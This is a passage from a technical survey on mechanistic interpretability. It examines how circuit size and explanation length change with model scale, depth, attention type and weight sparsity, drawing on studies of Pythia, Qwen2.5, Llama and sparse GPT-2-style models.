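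Tigges and colleagues conclude that larger models use more heads of the same kind, so the three-line description of the algorithm doesn't need to get longer. But this description is coarse. If heads of one type account for 50% of the effect at a step, heads of other types account for the other half, and a full description would have to include them. A researcher who wants to edit the model, or to prove something about it, also needs a list of the individual components.

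The agreement between sizes may not extend to other families of models. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested the indirect-object task in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token:

- In Pythia 1B, ablating heads that attend to the previous word lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points. Ablating the heads that looked like name movers raised it by 7.
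- In OLMo 1B, the S-inhibition heads mattered most, and ablating five of them cost 32 points.
- In OLMoE, the name movers mattered most, and ablating five of them cost 18 points.

Tigges and colleagues measured what name movers add directly to the output, while Xu measured how well the model performs without them, when other heads may compensate. This difference may explain why the Pythia result seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues. Either way, an algorithm found in one model family may not explain another, even at the same size.

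### Counting the available parts

Parameter count may not be the right measure of size for predicting the length of a parts list. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. The model sees five random words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. Their algorithm, ACDC, goes through the edges and removes each one whose removal barely changes the output. The number of edges in the average circuit follows from the size of the graph and the share of edges that the algorithm kept:

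| Model | Attention heads | Edges in the model | Share kept | Edges in the average circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 1,324 | 30.9% | about 410 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 11,467 | 12.3% | about 1,410 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 80,581 | 4.4% | about 3,550 |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 10,009 | 9.1% | about 910 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 80,581 | 2.8% | about 2,260 |

Pythia-1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410M, but its layers are fewer and wider, with a third as many heads in total. Its circuit has about a quarter as many edges as Pythia-410M's. Across the five models, the number of edges in the circuit has a correlation of about 0.2 with parameter count and about 0.9 with the number of edges in the whole model. Five models is a very small sample, but the pattern makes sense. A circuit can have many edges only if the researcher has divided the model into many parts, and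 widening a layer adds parameters without adding nodes.

The share of a model's edges that are in the circuit mostly falls as models grow, from 31% to 3%. The list of edges in the circuit can still get longer, because larger models have more edges in total. The same distinction between relative and absolute size appears in the first section.

The circuits in the table aren't equally faithful. Makou and colleagues chose a separate pruning threshold for each model. They measured how far each circuit's predictions were from the full model's, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The circuits they used to choose the thresholds scored 0.24 for the smallest model and 0.50 for the largest. Moving to a neighboring threshold changed circuit size by a factor of two or three. So the difference in circuit size between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which have graphs of the same size, could come from the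 thresholds alone.

### Many circuits for one mechanism

Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits, 15 from each model. They used four sets of words, grouped by how common the words were in the training data, and a fifth set that mixed them. They ran the extraction three times for each set, with new examples each time.

The circuits looked different from each other, and more so in larger models. Two runs of the method on the same set of words produced circuits that shared, on average, 79% of their combined edges in Pythia-70M and 38% in Pythia-1.4B.

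Yet the differences hardly affected what the circuits did. Some edges appeared only in circuits for one set of words, such as rare ones. Adding those edges to the ones that all the sets shared helped with the other sets 81% to 97% as much as with the set they came from, so they did little that was specific to that set. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appeared for most of the sets alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

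Redundancy can explain this. Suppose two heads can each carry the same information, perhaps because they sit in layers that do similar work. The algorithm tests the first head's edge, finds that the model still works without it, and removes it. It then has to keep the second head's edge. A small change in the examples can reverse the choice, producing a different circuit with the same function.

A circuit's size therefore measures only one of several sets of parts that are each sufficient for the task. An explanation of everything the model could use for the task would have to include the other sets, so it would be longer than any single circuit. The falling overlap suggests that larger models have more of these alternatives, although extraction noise might also increase with the number of edges.

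Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect real differences by training small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The tests correctly found separate mechanisms. But they compared circuits only within each model, so "one mechanism" doesn't mean that all five Pythia models copy words in the same way.

The parts can also differ between models of the same size. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model six times from different random starting weights. All six models learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. The paper's method picked out four to six attention heads in each model, but not the same ones. In one model they were all in the first layer, and in the other five they were all in the last three of the eight layers.

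Even in a single model, the parts included in a circuit depend on the search method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used two automatic methods to find circuits for the same tasks in five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined parts, while circuits that one method found for two different tasks shared 56%.

### Grouped query attention

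*Architecture, Not Scale* claims that the type of attention matters more for circuits than parameter count does. This claim depends on how an attention head works. At each position, a head computes a query (what information to look for), a key (what the position offers to other positions) and a value (the information it can pass on). The head compares the query at one position with the keys at earlier positions and passes along mostly the values from the positions that match.

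In standard multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped query attention, several heads have separate queries but share keys and values, which saves memory. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads in each layer but only four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set.

The paper compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. It ablated heads one after another in order of importance, and counted how many it had to remove to cause 80% of the possible damage. In the induction task, the model sees a random sequence containing A and then B, and has to produce B when A comes up again. The factual questions were ones that every model in the family could answer:

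| Model | Attention | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | standard | 5 | can't do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | grouped | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's text gives eight instead of one.)

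The numbers support the "not scale" part of the title fairly well. Qwen2.5-7B has 14 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-0.5B, but needs at most four more ablations on any task in the table. Among the Pythia models, the count rises with size on one task and both rises and falls on the others. When the researcher tested each Pythia model on the facts it could recall, the count fell from 135 to 36 to 4 as model size increased.

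The evidence that architecture causes the difference is much weaker. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, a limitation noted in the paper. The factual prompts differed too, with plain sentences for Pythia and a question-and-answer format for Qwen2.5. The six models come from only two families, which is a small sample for a question about architecture. A proper test would require training matched models with and without grouped query attention.

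The counts may also use different units, and the Qwen2.5 circuits for induction might not be smaller if measured in heads instead of ablations. According to the paper, ablating one shared set of values disrupts every head that uses it. If so, six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B, where seven heads share each set, can disrupt up to 42 heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where six heads share each set, six ablations can disrupt up to 36 heads, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B.

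Other measurements of Pythia give much smaller induction circuits. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu selected heads that attended strongly to the word after the earlier A and ablated them as a group. Ablating three heads removed 94% of the ability in Pythia 1B, and ablating eleven removed all of it. Pythia 410M also needed eleven, while OLMo 1B needed two or three. So standard attention doesn't always spread induction over many heads, and the circuits didn't grow steadily with size. But these models could barely do Xu's version of the task before ablation. Pythia 1B got about 4% of 2,000 examples right and OLMo 1B got 1%, or 20 examples, so small changes could have a large effect on the results.

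### What damage from an ablation shows

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both indirect objects and facts is in layer 0, the first layer. Ablating all attention heads in that layer lowered factual accuracy by 97% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 93% in Qwen2.5-7B. *Architecture, Not Scale* interprets this as a concentrated circuit that is easier to analyze.

Every later layer depends on the first, so ablating the layer-0 head may have damaged the model in general, which wouldn't explain how it does this particular task. The paper also removed a random head in a middle layer, which caused no damage. That shows that not every ablation is harmful, but it doesn't show that the layer-0 head is specific to the task. Testing that would require ablating other heads in layer 0 and measuring how well the damaged model handles ordinary text.

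Xu's 51-million-parameter models show why both checks matter. In the model whose four selected heads were all in the first layer, ablating those heads lowered accuracy at retrieving code words from 84% to 15%, and ablating all 16 heads in the layer lowered it to 13%. But loss on ordinary text rose from 1.71 to only 1.82 in the first case, and to 3.96 in the second. Task accuracy alone couldn't show whether an ablation had disabled a specific circuit or damaged the model more broadly.

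In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu found that ablating random heads in an early layer can lower accuracy by an amount similar to ablating heads selected for their attention pattern. When OLMo 1B had to continue sequences such as the days of the week, ablating five selected heads lowered accuracy by 81 points, and ablating five random heads from the same layer lowered it by 58 points on average.

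Some evidence suggests that the Qwen2.5 head does more than support the model's general functioning. Ablating it made Qwen2.5-1.5B switch from preferring the correct name to clearly preferring the wrong one, whereas a model that could no longer read the names might be expected to have no preference. But the wrong name occurs twice in the sentence, so a damaged model that tends to repeat frequent words would also choose it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for the correct name nearly disappeared, as would be expected from general damage.

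The problem also occurs beyond the first layer. Li and Subramani extracted circuits made of heads and MLP layers for six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and science questions. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating the same number of random parts of the same type, so the circuit's parts were important. But with one of their two methods, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.

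Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied from one example to the next. On average, only about 4% of the neurons in the circuit for one example also appeared in the circuits for at least half of the others. For heads and MLP layers, the figure was between 78% and 89%. A short list of large parts may therefore contain little that is specific to the task, and a list of small parts may have to be very long to cover all the task's examples.

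### Circuits for abilities that small models lack

Most comparisons across sizes use tasks that small models can already do. This keeps the function roughly constant, but it leaves out the abilities that people build large models for.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), an early study of such an ability, examines how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, hardly better than chance, compared with 68% for the large one. Even when the large model has identified the right answer, it still has to find and output the letter next to it.

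Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads (64 in each of 80 layers) and 80 MLP layers. Just 45 of these parts, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the correct letter. That isn't many more than the 26 heads in the circuit found in GPT-2 small, which has about 600 times fewer parameters. But the 45 parts are only the end of a circuit, not a whole one from input to output like the 26 heads. Lieberum and colleagues didn't try to explain how the model determines the correct answer, which may well be the longer part of the explanation.

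The researchers found it harder to say what the parts do. Some heads seemed to identify "the nth item in a list", which let them pick C when the third answer was right. This explanation worked for ordinary questions, but only partly when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. A complete explanation of those heads would have to be longer than "find the nth item".

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studies whether five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, can take a word into account before producing it. For example, a model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the word after that will be "accountant". The nodes in the paper's circuits are features instead of attention heads. Hanna and Ameisen obtained these features by training additional networks to imitate each model's MLP layers.

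The two smallest models always answered "a", and that fact completely describes their choice of article. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Its circuit contains features for "accountant", which activate other features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned word, the model became less likely to choose "an". Features for the planned word were seldom active in the two smallest models. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had some, but far fewer when they failed than when they succeeded.

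Here the larger model does need a longer explanation, because it does something the smaller ones don't. This is consistent with the finding that Pythia models of different sizes identify indirect objects in much the same way.

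## What extra layers do in language models

An extra layer could add a step to the computation, which would make a step-by-step explanation longer. For example, to work out who someone's grandfather is, a model might identify the father in one layer and the father's father in a later one, and a deeper model could go back another generation. But an extra layer could also do part of a step that a shallower model completes in a single layer. The deeper model would then take the same steps over more layers, and the explanation could stay the same.

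### The second half of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for added steps in several open models, mainly the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. On ten grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, they measured how much each layer changes the residual stream by dividing the length of the vector the layer adds by the length of the vector already in the stream. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The vector in the stream grows as layers add to it, so later additions would matter less anyway, but that would explain a gradual decline better than a sudden drop.

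The direction of the additions also changed around the middle. Most layers in the first half added vectors that pointed against the stream, which erases information, while those in the second half added vectors that pointed along it, which strengthens what is already there.

Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of the later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, although it affected the prediction of the next token about as much as skipping an earlier layer. They also skipped layers only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect at later positions. Layers in the second half had almost no effect there, apart from a few at the top. Most of the later layers therefore don't seem to produce intermediate results that the model uses in subsequent layers or at later positions.

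A method called the logit lens applies a model's final output step to an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. From about the middle of the model onward, the five most probable tokens under this method increasingly matched the model's final top five. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the probabilities of the next token.

The connections between layers are simpler to describe than the depth suggests, because layers in the second half of the network have little effect on each other. Eighty layers form 3,160 pairs in which the later layer could build on the earlier one, and in 780 of those pairs both layers are in the second half.

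Qwen 3 32B doesn't follow this pattern and uses all its layers. The layers up to about layer 40 seem to collect information independently, and the later layers then combine it.

### Harder questions and deeper models

Csordás and colleagues tested whether language models use more layers on questions with more steps, as they should if layers carry out successive steps. They measured this with a depth score, which is the average layer number, weighted by how much each layer affects later tokens. They used questions that require chaining several facts and competition math problems sorted by difficulty, with 20 examples at each level. The score didn't rise with the number of facts or with the difficulty. They also erased the information at individual tokens, one layer at a time. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model, whereas a step-by-step calculation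 would need the later numbers through more layers than the earlier ones.

Their most direct comparison of a shallow and a deep model used Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 28 layers, and Qwen2.5-14B, with 48. For each pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's residual stream from the small model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of 28 corresponded roughly to layer 24 of 48. The large model appears to spread the same computation over more layers. If it had done everything the small model does and then used its 20 extra layers for something new, layer 14 of the small model would have matched layer 14 of the large one, and the large model's last 20 layers would have been hard to predict.

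However, the diagonal is weaker evidence than it looks. Both models take in the same tokens and predict the next one, so their first and last layers should match regardless of what happens in between. The maps also show only which layers match best. Even the best match may be incomplete, and the large model could do new things in the part that the maps fail to predict. Csordás and colleagues tested only this one pair of models because training the maps took a lot of compute.

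Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work to four sizes of Qwen2.5. One of their measures counts the layers before the switch from erasing to strengthening. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, the counts were:

| Model | Layers | Layers before the switch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 17 | 61% |
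| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 28 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 44 | 69% |

The first two models have the same number of layers before the switch even though one has about five times as many parameters, so the number seems to depend on depth. Deeper models have more of these layers, but the share of layers that come before the switch changes much less. An explanation that went through only these layers one by one would still be more than twice as long for the largest model as for the smallest.

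In the two largest models, the switch came three layers later on math problems than on HellaSwag, but no later on competition math than on grade-school math. Hu and colleagues conclude that models don't use more layers for harder tasks. They acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. One measure, based on the logit lens, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model an effective depth of layer 20 for HellaSwag, layer 1 for grade-school math and layer 24 for competition math.

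### Averaging over similar layers

Extra layers might add steps or divide existing steps more finely. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) consider a third possibility in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. Many layers might perform the same step, each with its own errors, which partly cancel when the residual stream adds up the results.

One study measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and OPT models. In Pythia-410M, 99.6% of tokens changed by similar amounts throughout the middle layers. If layers added successive levels of abstraction, simple tokens should instead have stopped changing early while difficult ones continued to change. The few tokens that did stop early were usually the first tokens of documents. In deeper models, each middle layer turned the stream by a smaller angle, roughly in inverse proportion to the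 number of layers.

Smaller angles would fit both averaging and finer division, in which the layers divide a smooth path into shorter steps. But under finer division, neighboring layers should push the stream in similar directions, and the measured directions were largely unrelated.

The two possibilities also predict different effects of depth on the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If ℓ layers estimate the same quantity with independent errors of variance σ², their average has an error variance of σ²/ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so this part of the loss is proportional to 1/ℓ. If the layers instead take short steps along a smooth path, the theory typically predicts that the loss falls much faster with depth after full training, with this part proportional to 1/ℓ³.

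To find the actual exponent, Liu and colleagues fitted this formula to 203 measurements from the Chinchilla family of models:

loss = L₀ + a/width^α + b/depth^β + c/data^γ

L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited width, depth and data. The estimated depth exponent β was 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 without the first and last layers, which behave differently from the others. The estimated width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08, and the formula's predictions were off by 0.4% on average.

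These results favor averaging, but they depend on the formula, which assumes that width and depth contribute separately to the loss. The deeper Chinchilla models were generally also wider, so these contributions are hard to separate. In the study's experiments with small networks, a smooth path also produced an exponent near 1 when training was incomplete. Liu and colleagues say they can't rigorously exclude other mechanisms.

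### Why layers end up doing the same thing

In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a reason for the averaging. They trained small transformers on a retrieval task. The model receives many examples with numerical labels, then a new item, and must output the average label of the two examples most similar to the new item.

Standard attention is nonlinear. It can put nearly all its weight on a few positions, so every layer can try to select the two right examples directly. Each layer makes somewhat different mistakes, and adding layers averages them out. Peng and colleagues write the loss of a model with L layers as

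C + (A − C)/L

Here A is the average squared error of a single layer's answer, and C measures the error that the layers share. If A is 5 and C is 1, one layer has a loss of 5, two layers have a loss of 3 and eight have a loss of 1.5. Adding more layers cannot bring the loss below 1. In the experiments, A and C settled at nearly constant values as depth increased, so the gap between the loss and C shrank roughly in proportion to 1/L. The fitted exponents of L were close to 1, for example 0.93 to 0.97 in one set of tests. When the task was to average 16 labels instead of two, they were 0.79 to 0.88.

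Models with linear attention, which can't exclude irrelevant examples, stopped improving after one or two layers. On an easier version of the task, with only one example to find, one layer of nonlinear attention was enough, and adding more didn't help.

The design of the main experiment makes averaging almost inevitable. The examples' representations stay fixed, and each layer adds 1/L of its result to the output, so no layer can build on another's. When Peng and colleagues let the layers update the examples, the loss still fell roughly as 1/L for two labels, but for 16 labels extra depth no longer helped. They say the mechanism may not operate in full language models.

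### Tasks that need several layers

Some mechanisms can't work in one layer. The best-known is the induction head, which does the induction task from the previous section, continuing "A B … A" with B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how it uses two attention layers:

1. At B, a head in the first layer copies information about the previous token, A.
2. At the second A, a head in the second layer finds the position that now carries this information and copies its token, B.

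Without the first step, B and the second A would have no information in common, so the second head couldn't find B. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do the task. The second layer therefore adds a step that an explanation has to include.

More complicated versions of the task don't always need many more layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough even when the model has to match a sequence of preceding tokens instead of just one. In *Selective Induction Heads* (2025), the model also has to infer from the text how far back to look. Three-layer transformers succeeded where two-layer ones failed, but adding more layers made no difference.

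Depth also helps with language tasks, up to a point. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) compared models of different depths at three fixed sizes of 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. They kept the parameter counts equal by narrowing the MLP layers as they added more layers. After pretraining on ordinary text, the models had to combine familiar elements in new ways. For example, they had to interpret a sentence with "hedgehog" as its object after seeing the word only as a subject.

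Petty and colleagues found that deeper models generally did better, even when compared at points in training where they predicted ordinary text equally well. Csordás and colleagues mistakenly cite this study as evidence that depth doesn't help. On three of the four tasks, accuracy leveled off after two to six layers, whatever the parameter count. Most of the gain came on sentences that used familiar words in new roles. Even the deepest models consistently failed when the sentence structure was new.

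Prediction of ordinary text kept improving up to a greater number of layers. The best depth was 5 layers for the smallest models, 12 for the middle size and 24 for the largest. This would make sense if a few layers are enough to combine words and many of the others refine predictions.

The finding that harder questions don't use more layers is also disputed. *Turbo Connection* (2026) cites work by Biran and colleagues (2024) in which language models answered two-step questions by resolving the first step in lower layers and the second in higher ones. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), Curth, Lawrence and colleagues tested models on short stories about families. In one, Michael has a son, John, whose sister is Elizabeth, and the model has to output "daughter" as Elizabeth's relation to Michael. Answering took between two and ten steps, and every answer was a single token.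 Curth and colleagues think Hu and colleagues may have missed differences because they averaged their measures over many tokens.

In some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed correct answers several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Depth alone can't explain this, because Qwen2.5-7B has the same 28 layers as Qwen2.5-1.5B. Curth and colleagues call the evidence from pretrained models limited. The evidence was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models after the researchers retrained all the parameters on the task, but these models then did worse on chains longer than those in training.

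Csordás and colleagues found something similar in small transformers they trained from scratch on arithmetic. Later steps of a calculation used deeper layers, a pattern they rarely saw after retraining an existing Llama model. So transformers can learn to use layers as successive steps, but training on general text seems to encourage this only weakly.

### One function, many layers

Liu and colleagues reject the idea that every layer adds a level of abstraction, but suggest that layers may form groups with different functions. They illustrate this with Pythia-12B and the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They corrupted the model's representation of "The Space Needle", then restored one part of its internal state at a time to see which parts brought the answer back. They found two groups of layers that mattered, an earlier one that retrieves information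 about the Space Needle and a later one that extracts the city from it.

If extra layers mostly enlarge such groups, a description by function can stay two lines long, while a layer-by-layer description grows in proportion to depth. This fits the Pythia circuits that used more heads for the same algorithm, and the suggestion that later layers in modular-addition networks repeat the first layer's calculation. The functional description gets longer only when depth adds a new function, as when a second layer makes induction possible.

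Averaging can even make the short description more accurate in deeper models. In Peng and colleagues' main experiment, that description is "every layer selects the two most similar examples, and the model averages the results." It leaves out how the layers' mistakes differ, but the contribution of those differences to the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/L as the number of layers, L, grows. It also leaves out the error that all the layers share, which doesn't shrink.

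Some uses still require the longer description. Liu and colleagues cite research by Meng and colleagues (2022) in which changing a stored fact worked better across a group of layers than in a single layer. Anyone making such a change needs to know which layers to change and how to change each one, so the description gets longer as the group grows.

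## Language models trained with mostly zero weights

The language models in the last two sections are dense, meaning almost none of their weights are exactly zero. Each neuron takes input from every number in the residual stream, so even a circuit with few parts can have a very large number of connections. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models whose weights are mostly zero to see whether their circuits would be smaller. Such a model has two parameter counts, the total (N) and the number of nonzero parameters (L0), and the two had opposite effects on circuit size.

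### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if the next step makes it one of the largest. Training starts with all the weights, and the share kept usually falls during the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

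The model keeps one dense part, a table that scores how likely each token is to follow another, so that the sparse weights don't have to memorize common pairs. With 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Each entry is easy to interpret, but a complete explanation of the model would have to include all of them.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and another is to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that was sufficient to perform it, using much finer parts than the attention heads and MLP layers of most earlier studies. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel (one number) of the residual stream.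 An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

The pruning algorithm learns an on/off switch for every node, balancing the task loss against the number of nodes left on. It freezes each switched-off node at its average activation. It then adjusts the number of nodes until the loss reaches 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The size of the explanation is the number of edges that remain, averaged over the tasks.

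Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model and a dense model with equal pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at every target loss they chose. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged task performance, so its nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

Part of this difference may come from counting edges. Ten neurons that read from the same ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model, but might have only ten in a sparse one. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, then retrained it to recover accuracy. The circuits for recognizing one class of image had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than before, respectively, but slightly more nodes at the same faithfulness.

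However, removing weights after training may not have the same effect as training with few weights. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated OpenAI's comparison on models trained on simple English stories, but counted nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. So the advantage of sparse training isn't just a result of counting edges, but the factor of 16 may not hold for nodes.

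### A circuit with nine edges

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the task, the string opens right after a parenthesis, and the tokenizer treats `("` and `('` as single tokens. The circuit works in four steps, which OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) summarizes:

1. The model represents the two kinds of opening quote in different residual channels.
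2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels. One is positive for both kinds of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Its query at the last position is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies the type from there.
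4. A positive result makes the model close the string with a double quote, and a negative result with a single quote.

Suppose the text is `print('hello`. The detector might be 1 at the opening quote and 0 elsewhere, and the type might be −1. The head then copies −1 to the last position, and the model outputs a single quote.

The layers between the first MLP layer and layer 10 are not used for this task, because the residual stream carries the two signals past them. So extra middle layers don't necessarily lengthen the explanation of a task like this.

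The explanation covers only this task. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes still had one clear meaning across the training text as a whole.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. In its simplified form, it has 7 nodes and 4 edges. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a second head responds only if the average is high enough.

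This explanation predicts that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.04 among 50, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The unpruned model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability. A short explanation that correctly predicts new errors is probably faithful in the respects that matter for those errors.

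The researchers reached the figure of four edges manually, though, by removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. The channels in the circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out have another 1,217. They picked the three circuits they studied by hand because these looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

### More parameters and smaller circuits

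Gao and colleagues varied the total number of weights and the number of nonzero weights separately. Allowing fewer nonzero weights while keeping the total fixed made the circuits smaller but the models worse at predicting text. When they widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the circuits shrank and prediction improved. In this second comparison, models with more total weights had shorter explanations.

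One reason is that if a model's width doubles but its number of nonzero weights stays the same, each neuron has half as many connections on average. Each neuron is then less able to take part in unrelated computations, and the model can spread its computations over more neurons. Fel's network for absolute values, in the first section, similarly became easier to read when it had enough units to keep its two inputs separate.

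The wider model can also express more with the same number of nonzero weights. It can represent any narrower sparse model by leaving the extra positions at zero, or it can use positions that the narrower model doesn't have. Gao and colleagues estimate that specifying which weights are nonzero takes about L0·log N bits, since picking one position out of N takes log₂ N bits. For a model with a million nonzero weights, that is about 23 million bits if it has 10 million parameters in total, and 30 million bits if it has a billion. Training can use the extra freedom, about 7 million bits, to fit the data.

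The zero weights also lengthen a description of the whole network, because it has to state where the nonzero weights are. As the model widens, the explanation of each task gets shorter, but the complete description gets somewhat longer, by about 7 bits per nonzero weight for every hundredfold increase in the total number of weights.

The experiment can't fully separate size from sparsity, because widening a model with a fixed number of nonzero weights also makes it sparser. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did separate them, using a different kind of sparsity. They trained five-layer models on children's stories and limited how many neurons could be active at once, not how many weights could be nonzero. They then had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and use the description to predict when the neuron would be active on new text. Guessing would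 score 0.5:

| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8 neurons active at a time | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Making the dense model's MLP layers 32 times as wide raised the score by 0.10, and making the wide model sparse raised it by another 0.20. The score measures how well each neuron fits a short description, but a wide model has many more neurons to describe.

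### Limits of the scaling result

Gao and colleagues kept the number of layers constant when they widened their models, so the result says nothing about depth.

These models' circuits also look simpler or more complicated depending on the measure. In one test, each node could take only two values, one for on and one for off. If a circuit still works after this change, an explanation can leave out how strongly each node is active. The results were noisy, but circuits generally tolerated the change better in models with more total parameters, which agrees with the edge counts. They also tolerated it better in models with more nonzero weights, although the edge counts suggest the opposite.

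Training length matters too. Training on more text improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger, although the parameter counts stayed the same.

The tasks are much simpler than what people use language models for. The researchers expect their method to produce extremely large circuits for complex behavior in more capable models, partly because the nodes are so small. They also think some of this behavior may have no simple description.

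The team found it hard to keep larger models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Sparse models also require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros prevent this. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks, but its more flexible circuits can do only about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues therefore think nobody will be able to train the most advanced models as sparse models.

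### Small circuits that mislead

Drori found that pruning can produce a small circuit that doesn't reflect what the model does. One test used a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A model has no reason to contain a circuit for this task, but pruning found one of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The nonsense task did at least need a larger circuit than the sensible version, with "he" and "she", which took about 10 nodes.

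Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In all the examples that Drori used for pruning, the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model must have used something like the first method, because it was also right 81% of the time when the genders were the same. But when Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different starting values, many of the resulting circuits nearly always failed on sentences with two people of the same gender.

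These circuits came from a more aggressive method than OpenAI's. Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average, because this usually gave smaller circuits. With averages, the task with "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes instead of 10. The normalization step before the output also helped keep circuits small, because it amplifies the signal that remains after most nodes are removed. When Drori prevented this, the circuits became much larger.

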